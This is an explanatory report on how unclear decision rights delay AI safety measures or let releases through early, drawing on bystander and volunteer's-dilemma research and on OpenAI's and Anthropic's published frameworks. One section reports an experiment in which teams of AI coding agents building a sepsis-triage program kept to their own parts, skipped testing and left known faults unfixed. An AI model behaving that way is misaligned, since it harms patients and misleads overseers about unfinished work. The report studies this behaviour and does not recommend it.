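# Unclear responsibility for the timing of AI safety measures and product releases

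## The decisions at stake and what it means for responsibility to be unclear

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for dangerous abilities and then decide how to respond to the results. They can train the model further, let their own staff use it, sell access to it, hold it back or switch it off. Responsibility for such a decision is unclear when the people involved do not know, or do not agree, whose decision it is, who can stop it, or what happens if nobody decides in time. A safety measure may then arrive late, or a product may be released too early, because each person assumes that the safety work or the checking is someone else's job.

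### Five decisions

The first decision is usually whether to continue a training run. A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, because someone may steal it or it may misbehave in tests that give it access to tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a Critical level of capability at which the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

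The next decision is whether to use the model inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. Engineers might use the model to write code or to help build its successor. The company may do this long before a release and with fewer restrictions, and it may never release the model. At the time, OpenAI already required safeguards before large-scale internal use of some models with advanced hacking abilities, so the paper's claim that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" was a little strong. But a year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still found far less public information about how companies make these decisions than about how they release products.

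Releasing a model can involve several decisions. A company can admit a few hundred testers, sell access while keeping the model on its own servers, or let anyone download it. Someone who approves the first step has not approved the others.

Changing the safety rules differs from the other decisions because it alters how people make them. The legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld distinguished what a person may do under an existing arrangement from the power to change that arrangement, and Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* applies this distinction to the sharing of AI research. An executive who cannot approve a launch under the current rules, but can rewrite them the same day, has more say over the launch than those rules indicate.

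The last kind of decision is whether to halt something already running, which could mean withdrawing a released model, stopping a test or cutting off internal use. Managers can schedule a discussion of whether to continue training, but an emergency can happen at any time, and the activity continues until somebody acts.

Companies' own rules cover these decisions unevenly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine companies had set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six had done both. Amazon and xAI, for instance, had set conditions for holding back a release but not for stopping development. All twelve policies addressed accountability, but METR was counting intentions to set up oversight, and a company can intend that without naming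 who decides.

### Thresholds and leftover risk

The policies that METR compared are safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules for testing their models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards the models need. Most of them rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

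Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies use thresholds differently. Meta has treated them as points at which it withholds a model from release or stops developing it. Anthropic and OpenAI, in their 2025 frameworks, set a series of rising thresholds, each with particular safeguards. This second approach requires more decisions, because someone has to judge whether the model has reached a threshold, and someone then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

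Safeguards rarely remove all the risk, so a person or a committee has to accept or refuse what remains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines this residual risk as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model whose residual risk is within acceptable levels "may be approved for continued development and internal use", and OpenAI may also deploy it. That sentence doesn't identify who gives the approval. OpenAI refers the reader to an appendix of its other framework for more on who governs deployment.

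### One launch and the rights it involves

A decision right is the recognised power to propose, advise on, approve, block or reverse a decision. Carrying out the decision is a separate role, often filled by people who have none of those powers.

Suppose that on the first Monday in March, a company's testers find that its new model gives better laboratory advice than any earlier one. The model's score is close to, and perhaps over, the company's threshold for biological risk. The sales team wants to launch on March 28.

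The head of product writes a plan to release a product to paying customers on the 28th, with a filter on biology questions. She is using a right to propose. This right matters because a question that nobody may raise never reaches a decider, and there is often no sales team pushing for halts or rule changes to be considered. A panel of safety staff reads the test results and recommends a second filter. The panel has a right to advise, so the others must hear its advice but may ignore it. The chief executive approves the plan with both filters.

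Meanwhile the head of security finds that the servers holding the model fall short of the company's standard. He uses his right to block the launch, so the chief executive cannot treat his objection as advice and go ahead. The engineers repair the servers in four days and he lifts the block. On the 27th the board of directors hears about the plan. It could reverse the approval that day or a month after launch, but it lets the approval stand. On the 28th the engineers switch the model on.

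The chief executive is the final decider in this story, meaning their decision stands unless someone with the power to reverse it does so. The responsibility hierarchy is the whole order of who decides, who must be consulted and who can overrule whom.

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divided decision-making into initiation, ratification (approval), implementation and monitoring. They grouped initiation and implementation as management, because the same people typically do both, and ratification and monitoring as control. They argued that where managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, organisations survive by making sure that no one person has exclusive charge of both management and control. Fama and Jensen were concerned with investors' money, but a badly judged AI release can also hurt people who own no shares in the company.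 If anything, this strengthens the case for a separate approver, although Fama and Jensen did not make that argument.

The power to block a decision needs its own rule. *Who has the "D"?*, a short guide to assigning decisions by Paul Rogers and Marcia Blenko of Bain & Company, requires anyone with a veto to either offer an alternative or take the dispute to the person who decides. Passing a dispute or a warning upward like this is called escalation. Without escalation, the head of security's objection could have gone unresolved until well past the 28th. Bain sells this kind of advice, and the guide's main support is one story about a drug company, so it is more useful as a source of vocabulary than as proof that the method works.

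Written rules about who decides can also be misleading. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. If a chief executive has twenty minutes for a two-hundred-page report, whoever wrote the summary may already have settled the matter. A published safety framework is evidence of who has formal authority, but identifying who has real authority requires evidence of what people did.

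### Five ways responsibility can be unclear

Sometimes nobody has the right to make the decision. For example, a research team might finish a model and give it to three hundred colleagues as a coding assistant. The company's launch rules cover releases to customers, and its research rules cover training runs. Neither makes anyone responsible for approving internal use, so the assistant is used without approval.

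Responsibility can also be unclear because two people each have authority over when a product launches. Suppose one memo allows the head of product to set launch dates, and another, written a year later, allows the head of safety to decide when testing is finished and the launch can go ahead. If the head of product announces a launch on the 10th and the head of safety schedules tests until the 24th, it is unclear whose decision stands. Shared authority can still be clear if, for example, a rule requires both people to sign off before a launch.

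People may agree on who decides under a rule and still dispute whether the rule applies. Suppose a company requires safety review for every new model, and its engineers retrain an old model for two weeks, making it much better at writing software. Days before launch, the product staff call it an update, while the safety staff call it a new model. Vague wording like this is manageable if someone has the job of interpreting it. Anthropic gives that job to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out its framework. OpenAI describes a different approach to doubtful test results, in which it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

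In other companies, everyone knows their own role, but it isn't settled who makes the final decision. Suppose a safety committee recommends against a launch that the chief executive wants. Under the rules, the executive must "consider" the recommendation and the board "oversees" the outcome, but it is unclear whether overseeing includes the power to block the launch. The directors and the executive may well discover that they disagree about this only once the dispute has begun.

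The remaining gap is the lack of a rule for what happens when nobody decides in time. Suppose everybody knows that the head of security has to sign off on a launch, but the head of security is on a plane. If the company has set no deadline and no default, the launch page may go live at nine or may wait for a week, depending on how someone configured it. Waiting is the cautious default for a launch but the dangerous one for a halt, because a test that has started attacking an outside server keeps going while the managers look for each other. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a default for such a case. The company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them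 to pause the activity.

### Disagreement, bad judgment and deliberate delay

Unclear responsibility is one of many reasons that safeguards are late or products launch early, and several of the others look just like it from outside the company.

Responsibility can be clear even when people openly disagree. In the imagined launch, the safety panel and the head of product might have argued for three weeks over whether one filter was enough. If both sides knew throughout that the chief executive would decide, their disagreement was about biology rather than about who was responsible.

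Someone with clear responsibility for a decision can still make it badly. A chief executive who skips the tests to beat a rival to market has made a poor decision, but it was entirely the chief executive's to make. Indecision is harder to distinguish from unclear responsibility. Rogers and Blenko concede that "an indecisive decision maker can ruin any good system". An executive who puts off a decision for a month causes the same delay as a company in which nobody is responsible for it, but the executive's staff know who is supposed to decide.

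Some delays are deliberate. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Its reasons included a recent security incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. It also listed the work it wanted to finish before resuming. The report is good evidence that the pause was intentional, but it gives little indication of who had the right to order it, because OpenAI did not name the person who did.

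Unclear responsibility therefore explains the timing of a safety measure or release only if two conditions hold. First, before the event, the people involved could not have said who had the final decision and what would happen if that person stayed silent, or they would have given different answers. Second, this confusion changed the date, since a company where responsibility is unclear can be late for other reasons. The best evidence is the rules in force at the time, or messages from then in which staff ask who decides. Later recollections are weaker, because after a bad launch nearly everyone has a motive to remember that somebody else was in charge. If the evidence does not establish both conditions, unclear responsibility is only a possible explanation.

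The second part of the test matters in the case of GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company published a small version and withheld three larger ones, fearing that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text. A senior employee told Shevlane that almost all release decisions at OpenAI grew out of "a load of people in the organisation playing with" whatever it had built. Staff passed around samples of fake news the model had written, and some urged the company not to release it before the American midterm elections. Nobody in that account appears to have had a formal right to approve or block a release, so responsibility looks unclear on the first part of the test. But the employee said staff wanted to hold the model back because they feared misuse, wanted to set an example while the stakes were still low, and expected Google to publish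 something similar soon. The delay was deliberate, and clearer lines of responsibility might well have produced the same one.

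## How unclear responsibility causes delay or premature release

Decades before there were powerful AI models to release, psychologists, economists and philosophers studying students, firms and governments described most of the ways in which confusion about who decides can affect when something happens. Their work explains how unclear responsibility could delay a launch or allow a bad one.

### Leaving it to somebody else

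In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and the New York Times reported that 38 neighbours had watched without calling the police. Many commentators blamed apathy. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) suggested that the number of witnesses might be part of the explanation. Each neighbour could see lights in other windows, so the pressure to help was shared, nobody would bear the blame alone, and somebody might have phoned already. The paper called this diffusion of responsibility.

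To test the idea, Darley and Latané put students alone in small rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other speakers were all recordings. One of them, who had earlier mentioned being prone to seizures, began to stammer, choke and plead for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. The researchers varied how many listeners the student believed there were, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and find help.

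Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes after he began speaking. This fell to 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four others. The average response time rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students respectively.

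The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to respond. But no student who let three minutes pass went on to report the seizure.

Each person in a group can be less likely to act without making it less likely that somebody does. If each of n people acts independently with probability P, at least one of them acts with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n. For five people at 31% each, that is 84%, almost the same as for a student alone. But the group would have been slower. By 45 seconds, a lone bystander had gone for help about half the time, while Darley and Latané calculated that nobody in a group of five would have done so. The main harm to the victim was therefore delay, which can be serious for a company that plans to launch in the morning.

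Later research supports the effect on individuals but has narrowed the conditions under which it occurs. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) describes a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups. *Bystander Effect* also notes that newspapers may have misreported the Genovese case. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) likewise describes many studies in which the presence of others made individuals less likely to help.

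Obvious danger can almost remove the bystander effect. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, a small man became violent towards a woman. Half of the participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with company did. When the man was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. If company staff behave similarly, someone is fairly likely to act on a frightening test result, while a borderline one is more likely to go unaddressed.

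Whether people can see each other also matters. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, and help was more likely when more people were present. People on a street can see that nobody has intervened yet. An engineer who reads a worrying result in a channel with forty members is closer to the student on the intercom, because she often can't tell whether anybody has passed it on.

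### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game that produces the same behaviour among people who are simply weighing gains and losses. Suppose that N employees all know that a model has a serious fault, and that any of them could stop the launch by sending the chief executive an awkward email. If at least one person sends it, everyone gains a benefit b. Each sender also loses a smaller amount c, which might represent a week of friction with the product team. If nobody sends it, everyone gets nothing.

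A lone employee would send the email, because b − c is more than zero. In a group, each employee would prefer that a colleague send it, but would rather send it than have nobody stop the launch. Each employee's best choice therefore depends on what the others do.

Let q be the probability that any one employee stays silent. An employee who sends the email gets b − c for certain. An employee who stays silent gets b unless all N − 1 colleagues are silent too, which is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. If identical employees are all leaving their choice partly to chance, the two options must be worth the same, or everyone would switch to the better one. So:

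b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The launch goes ahead if all N stay silent, which has this probability:

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the trouble of sending the email (c) is a fifth of the benefit (b), the probability that nobody sends it is 4% with two employees, about 13% with five and about 17% with ten, and it never exceeds 20%, however large the group. The chance that a given employee sends it falls from 80% to 33% and then 16%. Adding employees doesn't make anyone better off, since each still expects b − c, the same as from sending the email for certain.

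The game has better solutions, in which one employee always sends the email and the others never do. The fault is then always reported, and only one person bears the burden of reporting it. But identical employees have no way to choose that person unless they talk or someone has assigned the job beforehand.

The percentages assume that the employees all know about the fault, would lose the same amount by reporting it, and choose once without speaking to each other. These assumptions would often be false in a real company. A junior engineer may risk more than a head of research, and anyone can wait a day to see whether somebody else has complained. Waiting might prevent a complete failure to report but still push the report past the launch date. Speaking up can also get easier when others join in, as with a letter that fifty colleagues sign. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025)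 models this effect and shows that a larger group can be more likely to act if the burden on each volunteer is small enough. Diekmann's game also assumes that one volunteer is sufficient, but an email to someone who has no right to block the launch achieves very little.

### Approval by one reviewer or by all of them

Responsibility can be unclear even when everyone gives their opinion. Three people may review a launch promptly without knowing how the company combines their answers into a decision.

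Reviewers sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organising people who make such mistakes. A project needs every reviewer's approval in what the paper calls a hierarchy, but only one reviewer's approval in a polyarchy, as when an inventor rejected by one firm can try another. The paper considers two reviewers, but the same reasoning applies to three.

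Suppose three reviewers each pass a sound AI model 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If all three must approve, the company releases 73% of its sound models (0.9³) and 3% of its unsound ones (0.3³). If one approval is enough, it releases 99.9% of the sound models (1 − 0.1³) and 66% of the unsound ones (1 − 0.7³).

Sah and Stiglitz showed that the better rule depends on whether the projects that divide the reviewers are worth accepting on average. If a bad release could help someone make a biological weapon, the company has a strong reason to require every reviewer's approval, even though it will then hold back more than a quarter of its sound models.

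The three reviewers will disagree about 27% of the sound models and 63% of the unsound ones. If nobody has told the staff which rule applies, the result in each of these cases depends on the rule that the person in charge of launching has in mind. One product manager might launch after a single approval, while another might spend two weeks trying to persuade the remaining reviewers.

The misunderstanding does more harm if reviewers adjust their standards to the rule they think is in force. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers in a hierarchy are more lenient, partly because they know somebody else will check the same project. If three reviewers relax in this way and start passing half of the unsound models, only one unsound model in eight gets out when all three must approve, but seven in eight do when the product manager believes one approval is enough.

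The opposite mistake causes delay. If three reviewers each believe that their approval alone will launch the model, they might become so strict that each passes only 70% of sound models. If the product manager then waits for all three approvals, only 34% of sound models pass.

The calculations overstate the benefit of adding reviewers, because people in the same company rarely make independent mistakes. Three reviewers who read the same test report will tend to miss the same fault. If they always agreed, three would be no better than one, and the choice of rule would not matter. Overlapping checks are more useful when the reviewers have different evidence.

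### Waiting for reviews to finish

Even when every reviewer eventually approves, the order of the reviews affects the date. Suppose three reviews take an average of four days each, with lengths that follow an exponential distribution. Short reviews are then common, very long ones happen occasionally, and a review that has already lasted a week will take four more days on average, the same as a new one.

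Three reviews take 12 days on average if they happen one after another, and about 7.3 if they all start on the same day. With all three running, the first finishes after an average of 4/3 days. On average, the second finishes 4/2 days later, and the third 4 days after that.

A company with clear rules will still take 12 days if those rules put the reviews in sequence, so a long wait is weak evidence that responsibility was unclear. Unclear responsibility adds time when staff discover late that they needed another review. With a fourth reviewer, the reviews take an average of 8.3 days if all four start together, but 11.3 days if staff learn about the fourth only after the first three have finished. And if the safety and security teams are waiting for each other's reports, neither review will start until someone notices.

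Real reviews usually vary less in length than this, because most have some minimum length. If every review took exactly four days, running them together would take four days rather than 7.3. But the same overworked person may be responsible for two of the reviews, in which case starting them together saves little time.

### Approving without checking

A chief executive who signs every launch may decide very few of them. Aghion and Tirole modelled a superior and a subordinate who each try to find out which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If she fails, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because she would probably do worse choosing for herself. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If the chief executive properly understands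 20% of launches and the product team understands 90%, the team decides 72% of them.

E is smaller when a superior has too many subordinates to supervise or when a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole showed that a superior investigates less when a product will soon be obsolete, because checking takes time in which the company could be selling it. This probably applies to AI models, which competitors often overtake within months. Sharing the checking among several superiors does not necessarily help, because if they split the gains from a good decision, each has a reason to leave the checking to the others. In some versions of the model, however, the benefit of having more people check outweighs this.

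An arrangement like this can be clear. Responsibility becomes unclear when the chief executive assumes the product team has checked the model for safety, while the team takes her signature to mean that she has. The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model may also have different goals from the superior, and may withhold information for fear that she will use it to overrule him. A product team with a launch date to meet could have the same motive.

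Some superiors let subordinates start a project without permission but keep the right to stop it later, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Stopping is expensive, so the superior does it only if continuing would cost her more. For example, an executive might refuse to launch an AI model because she expects it to lose $1 million. But if the model has already launched, and withdrawing it would cost $5 million in refunds and broken contracts, she will leave it running. The power to reverse a launch is therefore a poor substitute for the power to approve it, even when everyone knows who can reverse it.

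If the launch goes badly, it may be hard to say whose fault it was. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson argued against the usual answers of holding the people at the top responsible or holding everyone responsible together. Thompson instead asked what each official had personally caused, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it.

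People often excuse what they did by saying that somebody else would have done the same thing. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, pointed out that if this excuses one person, it excuses the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson added that blaming individuals for past mistakes is often not enough, because the harm can be out of proportion to anything one person did. An organisation should also appoint people to look for faults in its structure and answer for failing to correct them.

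Thompson was mainly concerned with who deserves blame after the event, which affects timing only if people think about it beforehand. A manager who expects that nobody will trace a bad launch back to her has less reason to delay it. But fear of blame can also cause delay. If managers have to sign their names to approve a launch but not to wait, each has a reason to let somebody else sign.

### What happens when nobody answers

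The same confusion about responsibility can delay a launch or let it through, depending on what happens by default when nobody acts. If the launch goes ahead unless somebody objects, the volunteer in the earlier five-employee dilemma is the person who objects, and an unsafe model is released 13% of the time because nobody does. If the launch waits until somebody approves it, the volunteer is the person who approves it. With the same payoffs, a safe model then goes unreleased 13% of the time.

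Defaults also affect what happens when several people review a launch. Sah and Stiglitz noted that requiring every reviewer's approval is equivalent to letting any reviewer veto the project, provided that reviewers can communicate without difficulty. When communication is difficult, the two rules can produce different results, because a reviewer has to tell somebody in order to veto the launch. Suppose the three reviewers from the earlier example are as accurate as before, but each has a one-in-five chance of not replying before the launch date. Silence counts as a refusal under the approval rule and as consent under the veto rule.

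| Rule | Sound models launched on time | Unsound models launched on time |
|---|---|---|
| All must approve, and everyone replies | 73% | 3% |
| Anyone can veto, and everyone replies | 73% | 3% |
| All must approve, and each may not reply | 37% | 1% |
| Anyone can veto, and each may not reply | 78% | 9% |

Missing replies halve the number of sound models that launch on time under the approval rule and triple the number of unsound models released under the veto rule. To find out which problem it has, a company could start by checking what its launch software does when a form is left blank.

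People can also be mistaken about the default, meaning what happens if they don't act in time. A reviewer may know what her job is and intend to do it, but put off reading the report until Thursday because she thinks the launch will wait for her, when the model goes on sale on Wednesday.

Safety measures also have a default, which is usually that nothing changes. A new filter or a stricter testing rule does not exist until someone starts work on it, and a running model keeps running until someone stops it. A company can therefore be slow to add safeguards and quick to launch products for the same reason. Some companies have changed the default for particular emergencies, as OpenAI did with its rule for pausing an activity if an alarm is still unresolved after 30 minutes.

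### Teams of AI agents

Experimenters can repeatedly reorganise groups of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks using software tools, to compare the results. They can't easily do this with an AI company. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other in the basic version.

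One task was to write a program that chose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the experiment, programs built by teams of agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the job. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all the models, these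 behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. This figure reflects a correlation, because the researchers assigned agents to work alone or in teams but did not control whether they ran tests.

The explanation was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation. The gap there was 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of it, which could have been chance. Srinivasan and colleagues also used only Anthropic's models, and they measured how safe the programs were rather than when they were ready. AI agents have no careers or relationships with product teams to protect, so the results are at best an analogy for what employees do.

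The researchers also tried several ways of addressing the unclear responsibility. They told every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any fault it found, including in other coders' work. This did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's code or send their concerns to the project manager. Making one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better, though not equally well for every model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements from the project manager. Coders could also fix each other's work when all of them were responsible, so the lead's advantage seems to have come largely from having sole responsibility for safety.

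## From test results to a release decision

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for turning test results into a decision about releasing a model. At OpenAI, one person makes the final decision after hearing from a panel. At Anthropic, two people usually have to agree, and in some cases two further bodies must approve. Both sets of rules are fairly clear about who takes part, but much less clear about what happens if those people disagree or nobody answers in time.

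### OpenAI's route to a launch

OpenAI set out its procedure in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The procedure applies to a launch if the model might plausibly reach a capability threshold and OpenAI has not already dealt with the resulting risk in an earlier report. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It can also include an old model under new conditions, for example if OpenAI lets people download it.

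The model first goes through automated tests. Staff decide beforehand what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. After the tests, they put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that might affect how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

The SAG judges whether the model has reached the threshold. It considers all the evidence, so a high score alone doesn't decide the result. If the evidence is limited, the SAG can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

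When a model reaches a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

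The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to launch and whether to accept the residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand information about it, and the full board can reverse it.

OpenAI states that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", which means that it cannot hold up a decision by failing to finish its work. For example, the SAG might receive a Safeguards Report five days before a launch and still be split the day before the launch over whether a filter on biology questions is strong enough. The chair can settle the SAG's view alone. If the chair instead asks for another week of tests, the chief executive can wait for them or launch on schedule without a recommendation.

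This rule makes clear that silence from the SAG does not block a launch. But OpenAI sets no deadline for an ordinary review, so the chief executive decides how long the SAG has. The fast track for risks that develop suddenly has no time limit either.

OpenAI doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive is the one who fails to answer. Since the decision to launch belongs to the chief executive or the designated person, the model presumably isn't released until one of them approves it. The framework also doesn't require the chief executive to announce or record who the designated person is, so an engineer who receives a vice president's approval may have no way to check that the vice president had the authority to give it.

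### Launching against the panel's advice

OpenAI promises not to release a model that has reached its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The SAG is responsible for assessing whether they do, but the chief executive can reject its recommendations.

If the SAG found the safeguards inadequate and the chief executive launched the model anyway, it would be unclear whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The chief executive could cite the right to accept residual risk. A critic could reply that the people responsible for assessing the safeguards had found them inadequate. The chief executive would probably prevail in practice, since the framework gives that person "all final decisions".

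OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, prohibits the company from deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable, taking the SAG's recommendations into account. But the framework still doesn't specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable when the SAG and the chief executive disagree. The prohibition therefore restrains the chief executive only if the chief executive or the board agrees that it applies.

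There is a reasonable case for giving one person the final decision. A panel with a veto could delay a sound model for months, and a chief executive who has to approve every covered launch cannot easily claim afterwards that a committee was in charge. OpenAI's version is weak because the chief executive, or the designated person, also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so a member who keeps objecting to launches depends on the person responsible for those launches for reappointment.

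Employees have some chance of finding out that the chief executive has overruled the SAG. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and staff can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information. The public is less likely to find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its own reasons for deploying the model in major launches but does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation.

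The board's power to reverse a decision has no time limit, and OpenAI doesn't require the chief executive to tell the board about a launch beforehand. The directors may therefore not hear about a dispute until after the launch, when reversing the decision would mean taking a product away from customers.

A second board is involved in Europe. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of the company's most capable models in the European Union, and its directors exercise "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. OpenAI does not explain whether this lets them stop a European launch that the chief executive has approved. The directors and the chief executive could disagree about this and not find out until someone tries to stop a launch.

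### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic ties its main approval to a regular report instead of to each launch. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for errors and missing evidence. Some trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who together make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any plans for development or deployment that follow from it. They promptly share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate body that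 elects a majority of the board.

The chief executive and the RSO also have to explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. Their counterpart at OpenAI has a narrower question to answer, whether safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risks, because one of them expects the model to do more good.

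Risk Reports come out on their own schedule, so a model can launch between them. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report in January, the next is due by July, and a new model is ready in March. If Anthropic determines that the new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the model at release. The chief executive and the RSO both approve Risk Reports, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the same procedure applies to these shorter analyses.

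The RSO's duties fill part of the gap. They include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", so the March launch presumably needs the RSO's approval. It is unclear whether the launch also needs the chief executive's approval, and what makes a decision relevant. The RSO is responsible for settling both questions, because the role includes making judgment calls about how to interpret the policy.

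Anthropic can start using a model internally before it publishes an analysis of the model's risks. It has 30 days to publish one after it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has analysed publicly. The next Risk Report must also discuss how the company decided to deploy such models internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Because the review happens after deployment, it cannot delay that deployment, though it may improve later decisions.

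### Using competitors as a justification

Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for the argument that its own models add relatively little risk, given the risks that other developers' models already pose. If this argument "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must also explicitly approve the Risk Report.

A stricter rule makes sense here because a company that wants to launch can often find a less careful competitor. If every company uses this to justify launching, none of them will wait.

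OpenAI has a similar provision, but it sets conditions on the decision instead of adding approvers as Anthropic does. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge that it is making the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

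The earlier example of imperfect reviewers gives a rough idea of how much difference the extra approvers could make. If each approver passes 90% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones, and their mistakes are independent, two approvers together pass 81% of the sound models and 9% of the unsound ones. Four pass 66% and less than 1%. The real difference is probably much smaller, because all four would read the same Risk Report and the LTBT chooses most of the board.

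Anthropic does not specify who decides when the stricter rule applies. The chief executive and the RSO might conclude in a Risk Report that a model's benefits justify its risks, and then discuss their competitors' carelessness at length. The report needs four approvals if that discussion was decisive, but only two if it was background. The RSO most likely makes this judgment, through the right to interpret the policy. One of the two people with the final say would then determine whether they have to share it. The board and the LTBT would still see the report afterwards and could object.

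### If Anthropic's two approvers disagree

Anthropic has no published rule for a disagreement between its chief executive and its RSO. Read literally, the requirement that both approve means that nothing is approved until they agree, which is a cautious default when the plan is to release a new model.

The same disagreement can keep a model on sale if customers already use it. Suppose the RSO decides from new evidence that a released model is too dangerous, but the chief executive thinks its benefits still justify the risk. They cannot agree on a Risk Report, so the report is late, and nothing in the approval procedure withdraws the model in the meantime.

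The chief executive might try to settle the matter by using their ordinary authority over staff. Anthropic's governance rules describe the RSO as a designated staff member but do not specify who appoints or dismisses that person. The board could also step in, but the procedure only requires the two approvers to inform it after they have approved a report, so they could be deadlocked for weeks before any director hears of it.

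The table shows what the two companies have published. Where an entry is "Not stated", the company may still have internal rules or habits that settle the question, so its staff are not necessarily confused.

| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Tie-break | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: launch a covered model | SAG | Chief executive or designated person | Board | SAG chair settles disputes within the panel; the final decider is one person | Not stated |
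| OpenAI: whether the framework covers a model, if doubtful | Not stated | SAG | Board, if its general power extends this far | SAG chair | Not stated |
| Anthropic: approve a Risk Report and the plans that follow | Internal experts draft it and others comment | Chief executive and RSO | Not stated | Not stated | A report every 3–6 months; no limit on the approval itself |
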